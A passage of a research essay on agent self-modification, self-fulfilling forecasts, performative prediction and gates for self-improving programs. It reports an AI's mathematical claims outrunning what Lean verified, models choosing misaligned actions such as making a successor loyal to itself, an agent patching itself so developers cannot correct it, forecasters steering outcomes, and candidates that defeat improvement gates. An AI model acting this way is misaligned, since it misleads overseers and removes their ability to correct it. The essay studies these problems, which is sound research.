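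Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, an agent following UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. If it did prefer one in some situation, its effective policy would be just as good overall, by Policy Fairness, and would contain an ordinary action in that situation. By Policy Coordination, the agent would then have to rate that ordinary action at least as highly as the self-modifying one, so it could not strictly prefer the self-modifying one.

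This conclusion depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. The agent's trust in itself comes from what the paper calls a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not from anything it knows about how it makes decisions.

### Relying on a choice one has not yet made

The main theorem replaces this assumption with several that concern the agent's reasoning about its own decision rule. Let m be a self-modifying action that the agent could take now, and let b be the later action that m would force. Let m̂ be an action that looks the same as m from outside but changes nothing. Of all the pairs that combine an ordinary action now with an action later, let (a*, b*) be the one with the highest expected utility. The assumptions are:

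- **Limited Self-Modification:** m changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and b does not modify the agent further.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** E(u | m now) = E(u | m̂ now and b later). Forcing b has the same value as pretending to force it and then choosing it freely.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** maxₐ E(u | a now and "the later half of the best pair" later) ≥ E(u | a* now and b* later). On the left, the agent has only a description of its later action. On the right, it knows which action that is.
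- **Action Coordination:** P(argmax_b E(u | b later) = b*) = 1. The agent is certain that the later action it will rate highest on its own is also the later half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** P(my later action = argmax_b E(u | b later)) = 1. The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though not of what this will lead it to do.

The proof compares m with the ordinary actions available now:

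1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, m is worth the same as the pair (m̂, b).
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair, (a*, b*).
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best the agent can do now if it knows only that it will later take "the later half of the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this description with "the action I will then rate highest".
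5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, it is already certain that it will take the action it then rates highest, so adding this information changes nothing. What remains is the value of the best ordinary action now.

So m is worth no more than the best ordinary action, and the agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself. It never has to know what b* is. In this theorem, unlike the two simpler ones, the agent leaves its later self alone because of what it knows about how that self will decide.

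Action Coordination still excludes some versions of the button game, but not all. If the agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance of pressing red in the other round, it values green at $5 and red at $2.50. This version is allowed because the action the agent rates highest, green, is also part of the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem, given in an appendix to the paper, required the best later action to stay the same whatever the agent did now. That requirement excludes the button game entirely, because the best later action is always to press the same colour again.

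### How much faith is enough?

An agent with limited computing power is less likely to satisfy Faith in Joint Argmax than any of the other assumptions. Suppose the program that controls the water tank must choose between two valve settings tomorrow, one worth 10 and the other worth 6, and will in fact choose the better one. Today it can install a patch that forces that choice, or it can leave itself unchanged.

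The program has not yet worked out what tomorrow's calculation will conclude. If it assigns only a 25 percent probability to choosing the better setting, it expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 from tomorrow's choice. The patch then appears to add 3, which gives the program a reason to install it. If the program instead expects 10 from tomorrow's choice, the patch adds nothing.

This doubt makes more sense when the program has many options than when it has only two settings. Suppose it has a billion possible plans for tomorrow and has examined one, which is worth 10. It may not know what it will find when it searches the others. Under Faith in Joint Argmax, it must expect the search to yield at least as much as the best plan is worth, before it knows which plan is best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and they call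 it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

The assumption also allows expectations that are too high. A program that expected 12 from tomorrow's choice would satisfy the assumption, although neither setting is worth that much.

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* (2018), an earlier forum post, relied on a similar assumption. If an agent is in fact going to take action 4, it must assign the same expected utility to "I take an action" as to "I take action 4". Causal decision theory violates this assumption in a game where the agent wins only by choosing the side of a coin that a perfect predictor did not expect. After each loss, the agent sees that the other side would have won, so it comes to value heads and tails at 0.5 each. But it values "I take an action" at 0 because it always loses. The agent would therefore see forcing itself to pick heads as an improvement.

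The post also describes an incentive for an agent to modify itself that doesn't depend on whether it trusts its own choices. Suppose an environment rewards an agent for performing a dance, and the agent isn't sure of the steps, but another program can perform them. If the agent can't predict what that program would do next, it has a reason to turn itself into the program. If it can predict each move, it can copy the moves and keep its own way of deciding.

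Exploration raises another difficulty for the 2018 argument. The proof assumes that the later agent always takes the action it rates highest, but an agent sometimes has to try other actions to estimate their consequences.

### What the theorems leave out

All three theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change itself, so it may be indifferent. If the valve program expects 10 from tomorrow's choice, it rates installing the patch the same as leaving itself alone, and it may do either. Installing the patch could matter to developers who had planned to correct the program overnight, because they could no longer change its choice.

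The modifications are also very simple. They always succeed, and they force particular actions regardless of what the agent would otherwise have done. The theorems for complete policies and for Policy Coordination allow one action to force many responses, but the main theorem allows it to force only one. Under that restriction, the assistant choosing between accuracy and popularity could force its answer to only one question. Its developers were offering a new utility function, which would change its answers to many questions, including some that nobody had thought of yet.

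None of the theorems treats a change of values as a separate kind of modification. The agent always uses its original utility function to compare the resulting actions, much as the realistic value function does. The theorems therefore don't show whether that function was the right one.

Demski and colleagues think it should be possible to relax the limit on modifications considerably, but not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because at any finite time it has seen only some of the consequences. The proof also relies heavily on the agent's ability to calculate expectations about its own expectations. The paper suggests using the reflective probabilities of Christiano and colleagues for this, but these probabilities take too much computation for a real agent.

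### Where does the prior come from?

An updateless agent needs a prior as well as its present beliefs. In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers this a disadvantage, because causal and evidential decision theory don't need one. A logical inductor would be an especially poor source for this prior, because its early prices can be arbitrary, which could make any commitments it would have made on day 1 arbitrary too.

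Demski and colleagues want such an agent to use what it has learned since then whenever that helps. They illustrate this with a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega's coin is biased. Every bias is equally likely, and the agent sees some practice flips before the real one.

Whether the agent should use this evidence depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose that after tails, Omega considers only what the agent would have done on heads after seeing the same practice flips. If the agent now estimates the chance of heads at h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h. This is positive only when h is below 10/11, so an agent that has seen nearly all heads should refuse.

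Now suppose Omega instead pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying, across all possible series of practice flips. Deciding to pay after one series then also raises Omega's expected payment after every other series. Averaged over the possible biases, the chance of tails is one half, so each percentage point added to the agent's overall chance of paying is worth 50 cents. It costs at most 10 cents, even if heads is certain after that series. The agent should therefore pay regardless of which practice flips it has seen. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions, but only because the prior describes the practice flips correctly.

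The researchers have not yet managed to build a logical inductor that reasons in this way. One obstacle is that UDT requires a probability for each set of beliefs the agent might later have, but a sentence listing all the agent's prices is much longer than any sentence it has priced. Sam Eisenstat proposed a way to fill in the missing prices. If the agent supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, its conditional price today for any claim is the price listed in Q.

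This makes the agent trust its later beliefs by definition. However, the agent could meet all of Eisenstat's conditions by being falsely certain that its prices will never change. UDT also requires the agent to judge the consequences of each of its possible responses, including responses to sets of beliefs too large for it to have priced. Demski and colleagues suggest further conditions that might make this possible, but have not proved a tiling theorem for the resulting agent.

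### Uncertain changes and imperfect faith

Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the special class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent estimates that every action has some chance of disrupting its later computation. This is closer to the situation of the Mars rover, which chooses a route rather than whether to modify itself. Some routes carry a higher risk of hitting a rock and damaging its computer.

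*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026) tries to weaken Faith in Joint Argmax. It is a draft on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who also works on AI alignment. The draft first lets the agent underestimate the value of its later choice by up to ε. Every other step of the proof is an equality or follows from the definition of a maximum, so the error does not grow, and no self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. In the valve example, the program underestimates the value of its later choice by 3, and the patch looks better by exactly 3.

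The draft then considers an agent that faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Under the draft's assumptions, the average error falls toward zero, and so does the average apparent gain from self-modification. This guarantee covers only the averages, so large errors can still occur in individual rounds. If the agent underestimates itself by 3 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and makes no error in the rounds between, its average error over the 1,000 rounds is only 0.012, but in four of them it would have preferred to modify itself. If the modification is irreversible, one such round is enough to change the agent permanently.

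The learning argument also requires the agent to find out which combinations of present and later actions work best. One version of the draft's theorem assumes that the agent's present action carries no information about its later one. In another, the agent explores by committing to try every combination infinitely often, but more and more rarely, so that the experiments hardly affect its average reward. The agent never has to try a self-modification, because Fine-Grained Fairness makes each self-modification equal in value to a pair of ordinary actions that it can try safely. An agent that makes its decision only once can't learn this way.

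The draft retains the rule that a modification may change only one response. It also assumes that the successor keeps using the same system of prices, and does not settle what happens if the successor has its own beliefs.

### From self-trust to trust in AI

Demski has since turned to a version of that case. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research mentoring program, he now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and more to modeling what happens at leading AI companies. He uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent that of AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. Both update on what they learn in the ordinary way, so the model leaves out updatelessness.

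Self-trust was easier to establish for a single inductor because its present and later prices come from the same algorithm. Two inductors may not share an algorithm, so the human side needs another reason to defer. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), Demski describes working on this problem with Anson Berns. They translated the results of *Deference Done Better*, a philosophical paper on when to defer to another's judgment, into a criterion for when one inductor should trust another. Berns has focused on showing which proposals for trustworthy AI fail the criterion, while Demski has focused on finding some that meet it.

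Claude Opus 4.8 did much of the mathematics and checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Several times, Demski found large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified. He is now rewriting the results himself to make sure he understands them. He notes that Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe people and AI systems well. He also lists things the mathematical model ignores, including self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction comes true because someone believed it.

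## What happens when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts?

Even an agent that fully trusts its own reasoning can face a forecast that stops being true once someone reads it. For example, after reading a forecast of 65 accurate answers, the assistant's developers added a fact-checking step and got 72. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem to a debate among economists and philosophers. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of social events were impossible, because people would react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that an accurate forecast can take the reaction into account.

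Suppose that before an agent acts, it reads a forecast that some event has probability p. Let f(p) be the probability of the event once the agent has read the forecast. The forecast is a fixed point if f(p) = p.

### One consistent forecast, several or none

Suppose the event is that the assistant accepts its developers' offer to make it value popular answers. The assistant is undecided and leans a little towards whichever choice is forecast to be more likely, so after reading a forecast p it accepts with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. If it reads a forecast of 0, it accepts with probability 0.2, and if it reads a forecast of 1, it accepts with probability 0.7. Only a forecast of 0.4 is still correct after the assistant has read it.

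Other reactions allow several correct forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Depositors read it and decide whether to withdraw their money, which gives:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points, meaning that each would be accurate if the newspaper published it. But the bank is much more likely to fail if the newspaper publishes 0.9 than if it publishes 0.1. A forecaster that only has to be accurate can therefore influence whether the bank fails by choosing which of these forecasts to publish. An agent considering new values could be in the depositors' position. If it reads that the new values will probably last, it may try harder to live by them, which makes them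 more likely to last.

There may also be no correct forecast. Suppose the assistant accepts the change only if it reads that it probably won't. Then its probability of accepting, f(p), is 1 when the forecast p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no forecast matches the probability it produces.

The contrary assistant has no fixed point because its reaction jumps. Since f(p) is a probability, the difference f(p) − p can't be negative when p is 0 or positive when p is 1. If f is continuous, the difference must therefore be zero for some p, which is a fixed point. For the contrary assistant, the difference drops from just above 0.5 to −0.5 at p = 0.5, skipping zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to forecasts over more than two outcomes. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point if any change in the forecast moves the outcome by at most some constant fraction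 of that change. For the undecided assistant, the fraction is one half.

### Answering at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how to give even the contrary assistant a correct answer. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

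Let an output of 1 mean that the assistant accepts the change. The contrary assistant asks the oracle whether its probability of accepting is greater than 0.5, then refuses if the answer is yes and accepts if the answer is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. But if it answers yes half the time, the assistant accepts half the time, so the probability is exactly at the threshold, where the oracle may answer at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a fair coin flip is the only answer that works for such a program.

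Letting the oracle answer at random removes the jump. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the assistant accepts with probability 1 − q, which changes continuously with q. Fallenstein and colleagues used a generalization of Kakutani's theorem to prove that a single oracle can meet these conditions for all programs at once. But the assistant must not learn the odds and react to them. If it read the number 0.5 instead of a random yes or no, it would refuse, and the forecast of 0.5 would be wrong.

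An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose the assistant values changing at 0.65 and staying the same at 0.8. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.65 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.425, and the question is whether that probability is above 0.5. It is above 0.5 exactly when changing is better, so here the oracle answers no and the assistant stays as it is. The method still works if the two values depend on other agents that consult the same oracle. Their choices then always form a Nash equilibrium, where no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

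No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that programs can approximate some of these oracles ever more closely. The paper also describes the assumption that all the agents share one oracle as hard to justify. Reflective oracles also don't settle which of several correct forecasts to give, since every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some oracle.

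### Reporting a range

Heitzig regards that choice as itself a danger. Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that predict and never act. But a system that can choose between correct forecasts is in effect acting, and it might learn to choose the one whose outcome it prefers.

Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities, selected by a rule that leaves the system no choice. In a simple version, the set is an interval. One end is the probability of the event if the system gave no answer. The other is the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly updating the forecast to account for the effect of announcing the previous one. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.4 if the newspaper publishes nothing. Publishing 0.4 would lower it to 0.355, publishing 0.355 would lower it further, and so on until it settles at 0.1. The newspaper would therefore publish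 "between 0.1 and 0.4". This is correct if depositors react to the range no more strongly than they would to some single number in it.

The interval leaves out 0.9, which would also have been a correct forecast. A second version of the rule includes every fixed point, but the newspaper would then have to publish "between 0.1 and 0.9", which is too wide to give readers much help in deciding whether to withdraw their money.

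### When retraining settles

A forecaster might also find a fixed point just by correcting its mistakes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants its model predicts are likely to default. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the model's predictions no longer match the data. Developers usually retrain the model on the new data, which changes the bank's decisions and therefore the data again.

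Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. The loss ℓ measures the error on an example z. Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest expected loss on the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles on a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where:

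- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If θ moves by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance.
- γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upward around its minimum.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as θ or the data change.

Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under this condition. If the loss is the squared error of a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. Retraining then replaces each forecast with the frequency it produced. For the undecided assistant, ε is 0.5. If the first forecast is 0, the next three are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35, each half as far from the stable forecast of 0.4 as the one before.

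If the sensitivity is too high, retraining may never settle, even if a fixed point exists. Suppose the developers with the fact-checking step react so strongly that each additional accurate answer in the forecast leads to one fewer in the outcome. A forecast of 65 then gives 72, and a forecast of 72 gives 65. Retraining alternates between them forever, although a forecast of 68.5 would be correct. If the developers reacted half as strongly, retraining would settle at 68.5. For the contrary assistant, retraining alternates between 0 and 1, and there is no fixed point.

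The condition guarantees success but is not always necessary. The bank run violates it around 0.6, where a small error in the forecast grows with each round of retraining. Retraining still settles from most starting forecasts. It settles at 0.1 if it starts just below 0.6 and at 0.9 if it starts just above, so the starting forecast determines what happens to the bank.

*Performative Prediction* has prompted many extensions. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes an extension to models that generate data and then train partly on their own output. Retraining stabilizes if a small enough share of the new training data comes from earlier models.

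### Do scoring rules reward honest forecasts?

Retraining fits a model to the last round's outcomes and treats them as fixed. A forecaster that optimizes its score may also account for how its forecast will change the outcome, and a wrong forecast may then score better than an accurate one.

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points based on its forecast and what happens. The rule is proper if reporting one's true beliefs always gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. This definition assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper.

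Squared error, where lower is better, is strictly proper. For the undecided assistant, the expected squared error of a forecast p is 0.2 + 0.1p. The honest forecast of 0.4 therefore has an expected error of 0.24, while a forecast of 0 has an expected error of 0.2. The forecast of 0 is wrong, since the assistant then accepts with probability 0.2. It still scores better because it makes the assistant more likely to refuse, and a more one-sided outcome is easier to predict.

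Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases, even when there is only one fixed point. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, a forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never both honest and the best-scoring one. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10 on average.

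If there are only two outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, one can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as one likes. But such a rule must penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and only a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest in every case.

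One remedy is to reward a forecaster for fitting the outcomes but not for changing them, as retraining does. Another, for an agent comparing two options, is to use two competing forecasters. The assistant could ask what would happen if it changed its values and what would happen if it didn't, then choose the better option. A single forecaster might steer it towards whichever outcome was easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proves that this incentive disappears with two forecasters if one's gain is always the other's loss, because an easier prediction would help both equally.

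### Training a model to predict itself

Training a language model to forecast its own behavior can create a similar loop, because the same weights produce both the forecast and the behavior. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured this in four models. In some of its test questions, a model affirms a behavior by answering "yes", and in others by answering "no". A model that affirms the behavior 70 percent of the time when this takes a "yes", but 40 percent when it takes a "no", has a gap of 0.3. The gap differs a lot between models, so a model can't predict its own gap from general knowledge of how AI systems answer.

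To make the training data, Blandfort and Pawar showed each model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the model's own measured rate. After one round of fine-tuning, they tested the models on 40 categories of questions left out of training and measured each model's behavior again. The accuracy figures below are correlations between predicted and measured gaps, where 1 means the patterns match perfectly. Drift is the size of the change in the model's gap.

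| Model | Drift | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after, for its old behavior | Accuracy after, for its new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior, but the training also changed that behavior. For Gemma and DeepSeek, which drifted least, the predictions score about the same against the old behavior as against the new. For Llama, which drifted most, the two scores differ by about 0.2. Blandfort and Pawar write that the trained Llama partly describes its old behavior, but by their figures its predictions fit the new behavior better. Qwen is a clearer case of a model that describes its old behavior.

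A high correlation does not show that the predictions are at the right level. If training raised every gap by 0.2 and the predictions stayed the same, the correlation would not change.

Training reaches a fixed point when it produces a model whose behavior matches its training data. Gemma came close after one round. The table doesn't show whether Llama would reach one after several rounds, since each new round of measurement and training could change its behavior again.

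### Text about AI as a forecast

Language models also learn from descriptions of AI systems in news, research and fiction. If a model learns from this text how an AI system is likely to behave, and then behaves that way, the text works like a self-fulfilling forecast. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. The models differed only in the text about AI they were trained on.

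One model trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on the same text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and stories. In one model's documents, AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning against the wishes of the people in charge of the AI system. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

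| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column matters because the researchers had written thousands of documents for each scenario in the first column, so the models could have learned those answers. The text about well-behaved AI also helped in new scenarios, but the harm from the text about badly behaved AI did not carry over to them.

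All four models then went through the same further training on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, versus 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained if the researchers added these documents only in the last tenth of the initial training. However, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what a self-fulfilling forecast would produce.

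In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. After the model was trained on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, the expected differences on the multiple-choice scenarios were smaller but still present. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document generally led to similar behavior, which was as good as or better than that of a model trained on neither. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. One explanation is that both kinds of document made the model more aware of the issues, which helped it learn good behavior later. If so, much of the effect did not come from the model fulfilling a prediction about itself.

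Even in the original study, the text about badly behaved AI did not accurately forecast the model's behavior. The AI systems in that text always chose the misaligned action, but the model that read it did so only about half the time. The study shows that descriptions of AI can change a model's behavior, but not that the behavior comes to match the descriptions.

### Why an accurate forecast may be no reason to change

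Suppose the assistant reads a forecast that it is 90 percent likely to accept the change, and the forecast is correct because the assistant goes along with what it reads. If a forecast of 10 percent would have been equally correct, the correctness of the 90 percent forecast is no reason to accept. The assistant still has to compare the 80 accurate answers it would give without the change with the 65 it would give after it. If it values accuracy and always acts on that comparison, it will refuse the change regardless of the forecast, so the only correct forecast is that it will refuse.

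A correct forecast that the agent will be satisfied afterwards can be just as unhelpful, as with the chess agent and its faulty interface.

The decision is harder if the forecast affects the consequences of the change as well as the choice. Suppose the assistant gives 80 accurate answers now, and the developers will assign their best engineers to the changed assistant only if the forecast is good. Forecasts of 60 and 85 would then each come true. If the assistant reads 60, it will refuse the change, and nobody will find out that 85 was possible. It therefore needs to know how the outcome depends on the forecast, because one correct forecast doesn't show whether there are others. If it knew about both, it could ask its world model to report 85 to the developers and then accept the change.

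## Can a test decide which successors to accept?

An agent or its developers can supplement a forecast by putting every proposed change through a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change. A gate may require a proof that the change is an improvement, or it may build the successor, run it on some tasks and check its score.

### From proofs to benchmark scores

The best-known design with a proof-based gate is the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts. One deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The other searches systematically for proofs, using axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function that counts the cost of computing time. It looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof of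 this statement:

Making the rewrite now has a higher utility than leaving the program as it is.

When the machine finds such a pair, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof search. "Leaving the program as it is" means continuing the search, so its utility already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for an alternative. The proof only has to show which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof search is worth the moment it takes to install the new code.

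The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent. The designers also have to trust that the proof system is sound. By Löb's theorem, the machine can't prove this in general for itself.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber thinks this should not worry us, because people can't do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt changes because they worked well in tests. They often have no alternative, since the effect of a change may depend on details that nobody can put into axioms. For example, a tool for running tests may confuse a code-writing program that is used to a different setup, even though the tool would seem to help any such program.

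Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced the proof with scores on coding benchmarks, which are standard sets of programming tasks. Each agent in their system is a Python program that calls a language model and gives it tools for running commands and editing files. An agent can rewrite its Python code but not the weights of the language model. The system repeats these steps:

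1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent.
3. The system tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

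After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects. The original agent had solved 20 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. For example, the agents had learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and have another model choose the best. The improvements also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent.

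When Zhang and colleagues always built on the latest agent instead of choosing from the archive, one bad change made later progress harder. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent include two that scored lower than their own parents, so a test that accepted only higher scores would have rejected them. Progress also soon slowed when the original agent wrote all the changes.

The benchmark score here measures how well an agent solves tasks, and it also stands in for how well the agent will improve its successors. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, point out that these abilities are linked in coding because rewriting oneself is a coding task. An agent that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. Their newer system also lets agents change the procedure that generates improvements, and it made progress beyond coding, in reviewing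 papers and designing rewards for robots. In the main experiments, however, the agents could not change how the system tested them or chose parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which instead guides the search with a measure of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants.

### Could a gate always be right?

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, treat agents as programs and ask what a gate could guarantee. Let p be the current program, q the proposed one, and J the true score, which may be impossible to compute. The gate V always halts, with V(p, q) = 1 if it accepts the change and 0 if it rejects it. It may have two desirable properties:

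- **Soundness:** if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p). The gate accepts only real improvements.
- **Completeness:** if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1. The gate accepts every real improvement.

Their Theorem 1 shows that no gate has both properties, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for a program that halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and let it be 0 for any other program. Suppose the current program p just outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now consider a candidate q that, given the input 0, runs the gate on p and q itself and then acts as follows:

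- If V(p, q) = 1, q outputs 0.
- If V(p, q) = 0, q outputs 1.

If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0 and is not an improvement, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the gate is not complete. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program like q can refer to its own code, and q always halts because the gate does. The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some behavior scores higher than another.

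The candidate resembles the contrary assistant, for which no forecast was a fixed point. A reflective oracle could handle that assistant by answering at random, but randomness does not help a gate. Suppose a gate tossed coins and was wrong at most a third of the time on every pair of programs. An ordinary program could then run the gate on every possible sequence of tosses, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if that probability was at least one half. That program would be a sound and complete gate, which Theorem 1 rules out.

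Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for anyone to write q, but q still exists. The source of the proposals may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from its past ones. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because Moser and colleagues don't model people as programs that always halt. Whether a person would judge every candidate correctly therefore remains an open question.

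Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem (1953). Under that theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Their proof adds an explicit example of a candidate that defeats the gate, and the same construction gives a result about search.

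Theorem 2 states that no searcher can reliably find an improvement on p in every possible list of proposals, even though a searcher, unlike a judge, doesn't have to classify every candidate. The searcher receives p and the code of a program that lists proposals, and it only has to return one improvement if the list contains any. Suppose the list begins with a new candidate q and every other entry is p. This q runs the searcher and outputs 0 if the searcher picks q, and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, it has picked a program that is no better than p. If it picks p or nothing, it has missed q, which is then the only improvement on the list.

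### Time limits and slow drift

These proofs depend on a candidate that can run the gate or searcher inside itself and still have time to answer. Moser and colleagues therefore consider a measured score, which is 1 only if a program outputs 1 within T steps. They also limit the number of proposals and the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run every candidate for T steps and return the first that scores higher than p. It picks only programs that are better by the measured score, and if all the proposals arrive in time, it finds an improvement whenever they include one. A candidate that tried to run this searcher inside itself would need more than T steps, so it would score 0.

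Even so, repeated updates can raise the measured score while lowering the true one. Suppose a program solves all of its 10 tasks correctly but takes slightly longer than the time limit on each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score, without a time limit, is 10. Each update then makes the program fast on one of the slow tasks and breaks another:

| Updates accepted | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
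|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises each time. None of these programs runs the gate or tries to deceive it. The developers would notice the loss if they occasionally repeated the tests with a longer time limit. Moser and colleagues leave open how quickly the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

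### What a cautious gate can still do

Theorem 1 rules out only a gate that is both sound and complete. A gate that rejects everything is sound, though useless. A better gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof of improvement, as the Gödel machine does, and this gate is sound if the proof system is sound.

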